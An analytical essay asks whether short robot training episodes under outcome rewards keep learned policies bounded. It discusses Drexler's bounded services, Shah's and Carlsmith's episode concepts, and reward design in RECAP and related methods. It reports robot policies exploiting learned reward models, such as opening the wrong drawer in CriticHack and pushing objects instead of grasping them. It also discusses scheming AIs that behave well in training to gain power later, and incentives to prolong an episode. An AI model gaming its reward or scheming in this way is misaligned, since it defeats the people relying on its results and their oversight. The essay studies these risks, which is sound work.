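# Whether short robot training episodes limit the agency that outcome-based training instills

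## Bounded services, robot episodes and the question of agency

Robots trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning through trial and reward, mostly practise in short attempts. Each attempt starts from a prepared scene, lasts seconds or minutes, earns a score and ends. Developers now use this method to improve general-purpose robot models, which raises an older AI safety question about whether training a system to bring about results also turns it into an agent with aims beyond its task. One view is that short attempts keep such aims from forming. The opposing worry is that home robots need longer tasks, more memory and fewer fresh starts, and that making these changes will remove whatever kept earlier systems limited.

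In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a charger into a power strip. The cameras do not always show the prongs and the socket clearly, and small alignment errors lead to repeated probing or failure. After each attempt, a human supervisor records success or failure, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The scene then returns to a starting arrangement and the arm tries again.

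Roboticists call one such attempt an episode, which runs from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. A reset then restores the scene so that one attempt does not affect the next. In the controlled tests at Physical Intelligence, where Xu and colleagues work, the reset put the robot just short of the insertion, with slight random changes to its starting position. The whole job, including grasping, takes 30 to 120 seconds, but the part that reinforcement learning improved lasts only 5 to 20 seconds. Other laboratories also train plug insertion in episodes. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured learning time as the time their robot needed to reach ten successful episodes in a row without human help.

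The policy is the trained model that chooses the arm's actions from what it observes. In Xu and colleagues' work, the policy is built on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which extends a pretrained vision-language model to turn images and an instruction into robot movements. Their VLA takes up to four camera images, a line of text and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, then the model computes a new sequence from new images.

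VLAs learn first by imitating human operators. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives two reasons for adding reinforcement learning afterwards: imitation works less well in situations unlike the training data, and it is limited by the demonstrators' skill. Xu and colleagues kept the adapted VLA frozen during this second stage and trained two small networks on top of it. One adjusts the movements the VLA proposes, and the other is a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. Between 400 and 1,000 episodes were enough, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets.

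This is outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on how an attempt turned out, not on anyone's approval of each step. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) likewise gives a reward of 1 if the attempt completes the task and 0 otherwise, whatever wording of the instruction produced it. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) also starts from a single success label per episode but subtracts a point for each step before the end, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one. Some developers add denser signals. Nie and colleagues combine the task reward with a running estimate of progress, and after 30 minutes of training their robots succeeded on 60.0% of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% using the task reward alone.

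### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest statement of the idea that a system trained for a task need not be much of an agent. The report, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before vision-language-action models (VLAs) existed, argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with plans of its own. It proposes thinking instead about services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client. Developers typically optimize a service to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

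Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translator program might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, yet it has no goal beyond translating the text it receives, and making it more intelligent would not widen that goal. Drexler relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and so implies that a very intelligent system can have a very narrow goal.

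Bostrom had argued that an agent with open-ended goals benefits from staying in existence, keeping its goals intact, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent, almost whatever its final goal is. Drexler accepts that these subgoals are useful for goals of indefinite scope and duration. But they are wasted effort for a task that ends when the sentence is finished or the plug is in the socket, because they would help only after the task is over.

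A narrow subject is not enough to secure this, however. Drexler himself recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that even an AI whose goal was to play the best possible chess could pursue it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a very narrow task, but the goal in Minsky's example has no limit on time or resources. Similarly, "insert the charger, with the highest achievable probability, however long it takes" is a different objective from "insert the charger within 20 seconds".

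Drexler adds that strong optimization can narrow a system, just as tuning a race car for speed leaves no room for passengers. He says this requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalizes resource use and side effects. Robot rewards meet these conditions only in part. A reward of 1 for a seated plug and 0 otherwise doesn't penalize scratching the table, and the step penalty in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* penalizes only time. The training also doesn't necessarily remove unused abilities. Xu and colleagues' VLA is frozen, so it keeps whatever else it had learned. The race-car argument is therefore weaker for these robots than the argument from short tasks.

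Drexler thinks reinforcement learning is compatible with bounded services. Rewards guide training, but a trained policy runs without them and need not seek them. He thinks even loosely supervised practice, driven by curiosity in human-like environments, could yield skills for bounded jobs. But his reassurance rests on the objective and how developers organize the work, and hardly at all on the training method. He describes a reinforcement-learning system with internet access that aims to move as much money as possible into certain accounts and could profit from crashing a power grid. He also identifies flexible action in the physical world as a special risk.

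Drexler argues that long tasks, which might seem to contradict this account, can be divided into bounded ones. He breaks service provision into consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading, and holds that each of these is bounded in scope and duration. In his similar breakdown of engineering design, one component turns a conversation into a rough concept, another turns the concept into a specification, and others generate candidate designs and test them. The project may take years, but no component has the task of optimizing the state of the world. He acknowledges that coupled services might still develop unintended agent-like behavior, and says the conditions for avoiding it need further study.

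In July 2023 Drexler reassessed the report in light of large language models. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single general model was translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions, with prompts and further training fitting it to each role. He took this to support the report's main idea, since general ability had turned out to serve focused roles quite well. He also conceded that language models can play the part of an agent with alarming plans if someone prompts them to, and that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. He added that using a little reinforcement learning for particular tasks, on top of knowledge gained in other ways, seems less hazardous than acquiring general knowledge and skill through extensive reinforcement learning. The first approach closely matches how VLAs, including the charger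 robot, are trained.

### Reward for the current episode

Drexler's report contains little about the mechanics of robot training. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) connects the two in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, and in the discussion beneath it. In the summary, he counts episodic reinforcement-learning agents as services. When a reader asked whether the argument assumed that developers could build generally intelligent systems that optimize for a bounded task, Shah replied that existing systems already work this way, and that current agents are best modeled as maximizing "reward obtained for the current episode". He added that this was not exactly right, because the value function is meant to capture future reward, but that the difference was small in practice.

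The caveat is easier to judge with the formula in view. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the value function that Xu and colleagues define is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}\right].$$

This is the expected sum of rewards from the present step to the last step of the episode, $T$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Training moves the policy toward actions with high estimates. So the policy does come to act on the future, in a sense. Lining up the prongs earns nothing at the time, and it gets a high estimate because a successful insertion tends to follow. But the sum stops at $T$. Nothing after the supervisor's verdict enters it, and Shah's caveat costs the claim little as long as the software really does cut off the estimate there. (Whether it does depends on what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls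 the incentivized episode, the span after an action whose consequences can directly change the training update.)

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI that selects actions only to maximize reward for its current episode. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then all the episode's rewards have been given, so changing the outside world cannot help the agent earn them. This argument depends on both the sealed room and the restriction to current-episode reward. BoMAI needs far too much computation to run, and robots lack the sealed room. A robot arm's task is to change its surroundings, and it does so from the start of the episode. The argument still applies to the arm, but only for consequences that arrive after the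 episode's rewards have been given.

Shah's claim describes what training selects for but does not establish what a policy has learned, since a policy with a wider aim would earn the same score if it behaved the same way until the end of the episode. Shah also thought that Drexler's separation of learning from performance did not address the case that worries people, in which an agent keeps learning or planning after training, perhaps using an external memory.

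### Goal-directedness and the meanings of "bounded"

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects actions for their effect on an outcome and adapts them when circumstances change. Drexler says that no bright line separates agents from non-agents, and a comment under Shah's summary compares Google Maps with a thermostat. Google Maps searches for a route and can plan around an obstacle, provided the obstacle appears on its map. A thermostat is much simpler but has a closer connection to the world, since it measures and changes the temperature of an actual room.

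The plug-inserting robot in *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) ranks fairly high on this scale. When the socket board moves, the robot realigns with it. When the board starts at a slant and comes down during the attempt, the gripper follows the socket's changing position and angle and completes the insertion. An arm replaying a fixed motion would miss the socket. That system learned from demonstrations and online correction as well as reward, so its behavior can't be attributed entirely to reward. Xu and colleagues report behavior that is easier to attribute to reward. On an Ethernet connector, their trained policy learned to press and wiggle when the first push failed, which no demonstration had shown. Short episodes evidently leave plenty of room for goal-directedness within the episode, and the dispute is about whether it stays confined to the episode.

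"Bounded" can refer to how far ahead a system acts, how much of the world it affects, or how long it keeps running. A system can be bounded in some of these ways but not others. A thermostat runs for years without looking ahead. A route planner may work out a ten-hour drive, but it finishes in a moment and changes only a screen. A robot that turns on a gas burner and leaves it lit has acted for two seconds and may burn down a house. The charger policy chooses actions for their effects over the next several seconds, and a factory could run it all day.

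Drexler's formula of results, resources and times does not separate foresight, reach and running time, and his readers have noticed the ambiguity. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Peter McCluskey explains boundedness in terms of which parts of spacetime a system cares about, which covers foresight and reach but not running time. An episode's time limit mainly concerns foresight, and only during training. It does not determine how far an action's effects spread, and once the robot is at work, its owner can start a new attempt as soon as the last one ends.

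### What the two sides disagree about

In its strongest form, the optimistic argument is that a policy rewarded for one short job has no reason to plan for anything later. Such planning earns no reward during training and takes effort away from the job. The reset also erases whatever an attempt leaves behind, so the policy has no later period to prepare for. Longer work consists of many such jobs in a row, with a person or a separate planner (a reasoning model that splits a long task into steps) deciding what comes next. When the commenter avturchin objected that work on robotics would produce agents in any case, Shah answered that robots trained with deep reinforcement learning would also be services, since they carry out particular learned behaviors. The reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)*, last edited in 2025, reserves the agent category for systems that carry out open-ended goals over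 an unbounded period, which is far from what a robot that can only seat a plug does.

Those who are concerned can accept all of this about the charger and still doubt that it applies elsewhere, because developers have practical reasons to loosen each of the limits. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), one trained specialist picks up a connector and another inserts it. When the robot ran the two in sequence, differences in the pickup left the arm and the connector in positions that the insertion specialist had not trained on, so the researchers refined both together. How one job ends then matters for the next. Memory can also carry over between episodes. The robot in *VLRLA* (2026) had to put a power adapter on a plate without being told whether the green or the yellow one was right. It received the reward from earlier episodes as an input, and its success rate rose steadily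 after the first episode. The policy is using its past, but this is no evidence that it acts in one episode for the sake of another. Still, Shah's remark about learning after training was about this kind of system, in which earlier episodes can affect behavior in later ones.

ESRogs, another participant in the discussion of Shah's summary, asked how much less bounded a task can become while the trained system stays focused on it, and how general a system one can make by composing such focused parts. For robots, both answers depend on which features of the episode limit agency. The charger experiment can't show which ones do, because it combines them all: a reward that covers only the insertion, an end after a few seconds, a restored scene, no later subtask that depends on the result, no memory of earlier attempts and no planner above the policy. A household robot could differ in any one of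 these and share the rest. There is no reason to expect that doubling the time limit while still restoring the scene would have the same effect on what the robot learns to pursue as keeping the time limit and letting the mess accumulate.

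## What an outcome reward reinforces in a manipulation episode

The reward influences what a robot learns more directly than any other feature of an episode, because it determines which behavior training strengthens. The charger robot received a single reward at the end of each attempt. But an attempt contains hundreds or thousands of movements, and developers have to use that one reward to work out how much to credit or blame each movement. How they do this affects whether the robot learns to hurry, to correct a poor grip or to keep trying after a mistake.

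*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes one complete method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), which Physical Intelligence used to train the VLA $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. The attempts are long compared with plug insertion. The two-armed robot with grippers has 200 seconds to make a double espresso or fold a T-shirt, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt, and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box.

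### One round of RECAP

The researchers pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task. The resulting policy succeeds often enough to learn from its own practice.

For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts on four robots in each round, without human help. For boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and another 360 in which an operator could take over and correct mistakes. Every attempt got one label, success or failure. In the evaluations, human raters chose the label by checking several qualities, such as how neat the fold was or whether the box was damaged.

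The label determines the reward at each step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every attempt loses one point for each step before the last. A failed attempt also loses $C_{\text{fail}}$, a constant large enough to give failed attempts low scores. The best possible score is therefore close to zero. Rewards are not discounted, so a wasted second lowers the score as much at the end of an attempt as at the beginning.

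Next, they train a value function that takes the camera images and the instruction as input. For an attempt that will succeed, the correct prediction is minus the number of steps left. In one laundry attempt, the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt the robot had already folded. The predicted value drops at that moment and rises again as the robot refolds the shirt.

The value function makes it possible to trace a failure back to an earlier mistake. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it later. If the value function has learned that such grasps tend to lead to failure, its prediction falls as soon as the robot makes one, and training can discourage the grasp itself.

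The researchers then mark each action as better or worse than expected. They calculate its advantage,

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t),$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the predicted remaining score given the observation $o_t$, and $N$ is 50 steps. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so this compares the robot's situation now with its situation one second later. If everything goes as predicted, the robot loses 50 points during that second but has 50 fewer still to lose, and the advantage is zero. If the shirt is further along than predicted, the advantage is positive.

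RECAP records only whether this number is above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff for each task so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, the share is about 10%. Human corrections always count as positive.

Finally, they retrain the policy on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line in the input: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The model learns to produce both kinds of action, and when deployed it always receives the positive label. Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in every round, which the researchers found useful for avoiding drift.

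Once the robot is deployed, its policy produces the kind of action that turned out better than expected in training. The value function has no role at this stage, so the policy doesn't use it to compare possible futures and choose the best. Any pursuit of an outcome has to come from what the policy learned in training.

### When a second grasp is worth the time

RECAP's reward rule determines how much extra time a given reduction in the risk of failure justifies. Suppose, for simplicity, that a step lasts one second, the failure penalty is 100, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones. The robot is holding the portafilter at a slightly bad angle. If it carries on, it needs another 20 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. If it lets go and grasps again, it takes 3 seconds longer and succeeds 95% of the time.

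Carrying on then has an expected score of $-20-0.10\times100=-30$, while regrasping has one of $-23-0.05\times100=-28$. The regrasp gains 5 points through avoided failures and costs 3 in time, so training favors it. If it raised the success rate by only 2 points, to 92%, its expected score would be $-31$ and training would favor carrying on. More generally, an action that adds $\Delta t$ steps and raises the probability of success by $\Delta p$ is worthwhile when

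$$C_{\text{fail}}\,\Delta p>\Delta t.$$

At a realistic control rate of 50 commands a second, a 3-second regrasp loses 150 points. With a failure penalty of 10,000 points, one for each step of a 200-second attempt, the regrasp would increase the expected reward if it raised the success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. Increasing the penalty makes the robot more careful and less hasty.

RECAP may not reinforce a useful regrasp, for two reasons. First, an action's advantage must exceed the cutoff to count as positive, so a regrasp that helps only slightly may still get the negative label. Second, the advantage is relative to what the robot usually does, so training strengthens actions that improve on its current habits. If the robot already regrasps every time in this situation, the value function's prediction will include the benefit, and the regrasp will have an advantage near zero.

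The rule also encourages the robot to keep trying. A robot that stops moving still loses a point per step until the attempt ends, and then receives the failure penalty. As long as there's some chance of success and no other way to end the attempt sooner, trying again has a better expected score than stopping. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly occurred because the robot ran out of time.

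### How much the robots improved

After the model practiced on the robot, its throughput (successes per hour) more than doubled on the espresso and mixed laundry tasks. Failures fell by about half. Success rates were above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. Most attempts at T-shirts and shorts had already succeeded, so the gain there was mainly in speed, with throughput rising by 50% over two rounds. Box assembly got slower in the first round, but its throughput doubled in the second.

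Some of this improvement could be due to human corrections, which are a form of imitation. But the T-shirt practice used none, and neither did an experiment in which the researchers laid out a shirt so that the starting policy often folded it wrongly. They counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also report that a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's unaided attempts, performed worse on T-shirts and shorts than the full method. Outcome-based training evidently contributed something that imitation did not.

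Amin and colleagues report that one trained robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Physical Intelligence says the espresso robot worked from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. It also says that the laundry robot folded 50 items and that a robot in a factory assembled and labeled 59 boxes for chocolates.

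These are long running times, but a policy can run for a long time without planning far ahead. Each practice attempt used to train the espresso robot ended with a drink or a failure, and no reward depended on how many drinks the robot made in a day. RECAP retrains the policy between batches of attempts, so the policy doesn't learn while it works.

### Different scores, different habits

Xu and colleagues use a simpler reward, the supervisor's 1 or 0, with no time penalty. Speed still matters because the discount factor $\gamma$ makes a success $n$ steps away worth $\gamma^n$. This creates another tradeoff between time and risk, though a less visible one. At 50 steps a second, the regrasp that takes 3 seconds and raises success from 90% to 95% is worthwhile only if $0.95\,\gamma^{150}>0.90$, which requires a discount factor above roughly 0.9996.

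The robots became more reliable and faster. Success on the hardest part of a screw-driving task rose from 20% to 65%. The robots completed the critical parts of the charger and Ethernet tasks about three times as fast as before, and half of the trained policy's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

Before this training, the robot often probed the Ethernet port by approaching, backing off, adjusting and trying again, sometimes several times. Afterwards it usually inserted the connector in one fluid motion and wiggled it only if that failed. The reward thus made the robot less persistent, in the sense that it tried fewer separate times. Outcome-based training reinforces repeated attempts only when repeating is the best way to succeed.

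Xu and colleagues also penalize the policy for departing from the movement the VLA proposes. Removing this penalty reduced performance more than removing any other component. The trained behavior is therefore largely a local adjustment of imitated behavior, which limits how much the reward can change it.

In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to combining success and speed in a single score. They argue that once a robot usually succeeds, the success label can't distinguish an efficient attempt from a slow one. Their value function has two outputs. One estimates viability, the probability $p$ that the attempt will still succeed, and learns from both successes and failures. The other estimates the number of steps left until success and learns only from successes, because failed attempts never reach that point.

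Each movement in a successful attempt then receives a weight

$$g=1+\tanh\big((1-p)A_v+p\,A_e\big),$$

where $A_v$ is the improvement in viability, measured in log-odds, and $A_e$ is progress toward completion relative to expectation. The policy imitates its own successful attempts, and movements with higher weights count for more. Movements from its failed attempts get a weight of zero. When success is doubtful, $p$ is low and the weight depends mostly on viability. When success is likely, it depends mostly on speed.

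This method would give less weight to the portafilter regrasp, which RECAP's rule favors when the penalty is 100. At a 90% chance of success, the formula multiplies the speed term by 0.9 and the viability term by 0.1. If the regrasp takes three one-second steps that bring the robot no closer to finishing, each gets a weight of about 0.3, compared with 1 for a step that goes as expected. Fang and colleagues show a similar case from a real attempt at filling and zipping a pencil pouch. During a confused regrasp, the estimated chance of success stayed high but progress stalled, and the method reduced the weight. It increased the weight of a successful second grasp that sharply raised the chance of success.

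They tested the method on the pencil pouch, a paper bag that the robot had to open and put a bottle in, and a drawstring bag that it had to fill with three snacks. Imitation alone succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of attempts. After an initial phase in which every method had the same training budget, theirs reached 60%, 78% and 22%, the highest rate on each task. With further rounds, which also weighted the human corrections, the best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%. The equal-budget figures are the fairer comparison. One of the competing methods used RECAP's filtering of actions but not its positive and negative labels, so the experiment does not show whether their method is better than the complete RECAP method. The speed estimate shortened successful attempts on all three tasks.

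The Zioneer Robot Team's *Z-1* (2026) uses a training method that compares a group of attempts at the same task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds and scores 1, none is above average, so *Z-1* reduces the reward for each success according to how long it took. With ordinary averaging, the slower successes would then count as negative examples, which could encourage short attempts at the expense of reliable ones. When a whole group succeeds, *Z-1* therefore measures each attempt against the slowest, so the slowest gets zero and none gets a negative score.

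A reward for each step can also encourage a robot to take longer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a model to estimate the probability of success throughout an attempt, which gives more frequent feedback than a single judgment at the end. They noticed that using this probability directly as the reward might favor longer attempts. For example, a robot that hovered beside a socket for 100 steps at an estimated 95% chance of success would collect 95 points, while one that plugged in the charger immediately would collect about 1. They therefore subtract 1 from the probability at every step, so hovering loses 5 points over those 100 steps, and a step with an estimated 100% chance of success loses none.

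The sign of the reward per step matters for Drexler's idea of a bounded service. When the reward for each step is negative, the best policy finishes its task and stops. If it is positive, a policy can collect more reward by leaving the task unfinished or otherwise prolonging the attempt. A badly designed reward could therefore create a small version of Bostrom's incentive to stay in existence within a short episode, even if the policy has no goal beyond that episode.

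### Shortcuts that no demonstrator showed

An outcome reward does not specify how the robot should achieve the result. *SimpleVLA-RL*, a training framework presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, provides a clear example. The demonstrations all showed the robot grasping an object, moving it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward only for the final result, the policy pushed the object to its destination instead. The paper calls this behavior "pushcut".

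Pushcut is better evidence of goal-directedness than a higher success rate would be. A policy can raise its success rate by copying the demonstrations more accurately, but copying can't teach it a strategy that none of them contains. The reward reinforced pushing because of its result. Random variation during practice could have produced a few pushes that happened to succeed, and training would then have made pushing more common, so the policy need not have planned to avoid grasping.

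Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on what people want beyond the scored result. Pushing a can across a table is usually fine, but pushing a full glass may not be. In the collar experiment, Amin and colleagues responded to an unwanted result by making the definition of success stricter, and practice then largely removed the behavior. A stricter definition works for faults that developers have noticed and can judge from the attempt. A verdict given when the attempt ends will not reflect faults that appear only later, such as a connector weakened by wiggling.

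### When a model judges success

Human labeling takes time. Amin and colleagues list it among the human work their system still requires, and Xu and colleagues suggest using reward models to automate some of that work in theirs. A reward model uses the robot's camera images to estimate how well the robot is following the instruction. But the policy then trains on those estimates, including their errors.

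*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can exploit a success classifier, a model that sorts situations into successes and failures, by reaching situations unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier may mislabel as successes. Preventing this entirely would require examples of failure from every kind of situation the robot could reach. Instead, the paper proposes asking a person to label a modest number of situations during training.

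*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case that arose in an ordinary situation. The researchers instructed a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained its policy in simulation against Robometer, a learned reward model that takes eight frames of an attempt as input. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer further also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not clearly change. The policy, task and training method were the same, so the difference was due to the reward.

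They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Policy | Correct drawer opened | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer's score with the other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

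A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer's score had worked. Testing the reward model beforehand might not reveal the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure is high because in most failures the robot accomplishes very little, and those failures are easy to recognize.

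Easy failures also explain why the wrong-drawer behavior grows. Luo and colleagues analyze training that rewards high scores while keeping the policy close to its starting point. In theory, the best policy under those conditions changes the probability of each possible attempt $\tau$ according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the score and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting behavior. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. It doesn't have to score better than success. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores far above an attempt in which the arm achieves almost nothing, and training converts some of those attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures.

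In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube while a decoy stood nearby. Before training, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The researchers also used the rule to find a remedy (the last row of the table). They rendered each attempt's images again with any object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

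A success detector can also determine when an episode ends. Robometer's published training recipe penalizes each step and stops the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of the successes. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a fairly reliable way to end the attempt and avoid further penalties. Training with this recipe again increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A short episode with a clear stopping rule still needs some way to detect that the task is done.

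None of this requires the policy to have any representation of Robometer. A policy that had learned to open whichever drawer moves most easily would behave the same way as one that had learned to obtain high scores, so these experiments can't distinguish the two. They do show that outcome-based training can strengthen the pursuit of a result nobody asked for, within an ordinary short episode. It is unclear how common the problem is. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, reports that robotics research has largely not addressed how far a policy can train against a learned judge before the scores stop reflecting the task. Most claims that a reward model resists exploitation come from the people who built it. The survey proposes scoring each policy again with a panel of judges that were not used in its training, since a policy that has learned only to score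 well with its own judge should do badly with the others.

### Persistence within the attempt

The clearest sign of persistence is recovery from mistakes. Fang and colleagues compared their trained policy with the imitation-only policy after errors such as a failed grasp, a misaligned insertion or a dropped object. The imitation-only policy repeated the failed movement or got stuck in a loop, while the trained policy made corrective movements and finished the task. They present only three comparisons, which show that the trained policy can recover but not how often it does. Still, one would expect this behavior from an outcome reward, because a successful recovery turns a likely failure into a success.

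Such a policy is more goal-directed than the one it started from. Pushcut shows that it can also abandon the demonstrated method when another works. The wrong-drawer experiments show that it pursues the result that earned reward in practice, which may differ from the one in the instruction.

As with the charger robot, the rewards don't depend on what happens after the episode. In RECAP, the sum of rewards starts over with each shirt. Developers sometimes include later needs in the definition of success. For example, a folded T-shirt counts only if the robot stacks it in the top right corner of the table, which presumably leaves room to fold the next one. But the robot is rewarded for where it puts this shirt, whatever happens to the next. Training can therefore make a policy much more persistent in folding and stacking one shirt without rewarding it for what happens to the pile afterwards.

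## How far the training signal reaches in time

Developers decide what counts as an episode, but how far into the future rewards affect a policy's training also depends on the software. A training update can cover less time than the whole attempt if the software discounts later rewards heavily, or more if it adds an estimate of what would have happened next.

Carlsmith introduced two terms for this problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers have chosen, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a chatbot or one attempt to plug in a charger. The incentivized episode lasts only as long as an action's consequences can still directly affect the training update. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, nothing after July 1 can affect an update,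 so the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be far shorter.

The training signal can reach further in time than whatever unit is called an episode. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token could be called an episode, but Carlsmith notes that the usual way of training these models also pushes them to do work that helps with later tokens. Similarly, RECAP evaluates a robot's action by how things stand one second later, but this evaluation relies on a value function that predicts the score to the end of the attempt, so the signal reaches much further than one second.

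Developers can also lengthen the period over which consequences shape a policy without changing the reward. If they train several policies and keep the one that works best over a full day, that selection depends on a day's worth of consequences, spanning many episodes. Carlsmith thinks such selection may be much weaker than the training updates themselves.

### What training cannot punish

Suppose training rewards a policy for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The software computes that reward before the eleventh minute, so a policy that ignores what happens then can score as well as one that plans for it. Training has no direct way to correct a policy for ignoring the eleventh minute.

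This argument is Carlsmith's. Like Shah's claim about reward for the current episode, it is about what training selects for, not what a policy has learned. A policy that aimed for as many coins as possible over all time might collect just as many in the first ten minutes as one that aimed only for coins in those ten minutes.

Carlsmith also admits that a longer-range aim might earn more reward than a short-range one, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for the task. And supervisors can reward behavior now because they expect it to have good results later, as when a company rewards decisions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. Carlsmith's definition excludes such predictions, so only consequences that have actually happened extend the incentivized episode.

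### Is the concept confused?

A reader who commented under Carlsmith's text argued that the only period we know by definition to be free of training pressure is the time after training ends. For any shorter period, we have to find out whether it is free of that pressure. A definition can identify the events that create incentives but not what those events incentivize, and the reader proposed "incentivizing episode" as a better name.

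The reader's main example is a developer who tries to reward concern for later consequences. The developer could reward whatever behavior best indicates such concern or, with very good tools for reading a model's internal workings, reward the concern itself. All the rewards would arrive within the episode, yet it would be strange to say that this training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens afterwards. On this view, the pressure depends on how reliably the concern goes together with what is rewarded. Someone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they adjust. So training creates pressure toward a longer-range goal whenever such a goal is more common among policies that do well in the episode.

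The objection succeeds against the inference that, because an episode lasts 20 seconds, training can't be encouraging concern for anything later. RECAP's rule about where to stack a folded T-shirt is a mild counterexample. The verdict on one shirt comes before the robot folds the next, yet the rule favors behavior that helps with the next one, because whoever wrote the rule was thinking ahead.

More narrowly, a reward that depends only on what happened before the verdict can't favor one of two policies that behave identically until then. Developers could tell the two apart by inspecting their internals, but the raters in RECAP inspect only the shirts. Other aspects of training, such as a tendency to find simpler solutions, may still favor one of the policies, and the reader's correlations matter here.

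The incentivized episode is therefore a useful description of what information reaches the update, but a poor guide to what the policy ends up pursuing. Carlsmith would probably accept most of this. In the same text, he warns that readers will confuse the two kinds of episode and be falsely reassured, and he recommends examining the details of the training process and running experiments.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

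For robots, many of the relevant details are in a few lines of mathematics. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out two sums of future reward that training might maximize. One, the finite-horizon return, is the kind of sum in the charger robot's value function, which stops at the last step $T$. The other has no time limit:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-1}R_{t+k}.$$

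Here $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead. The discount weights $\gamma^{\,k-1}$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 100 steps, or 10 seconds for a robot that makes 10 decisions a second.

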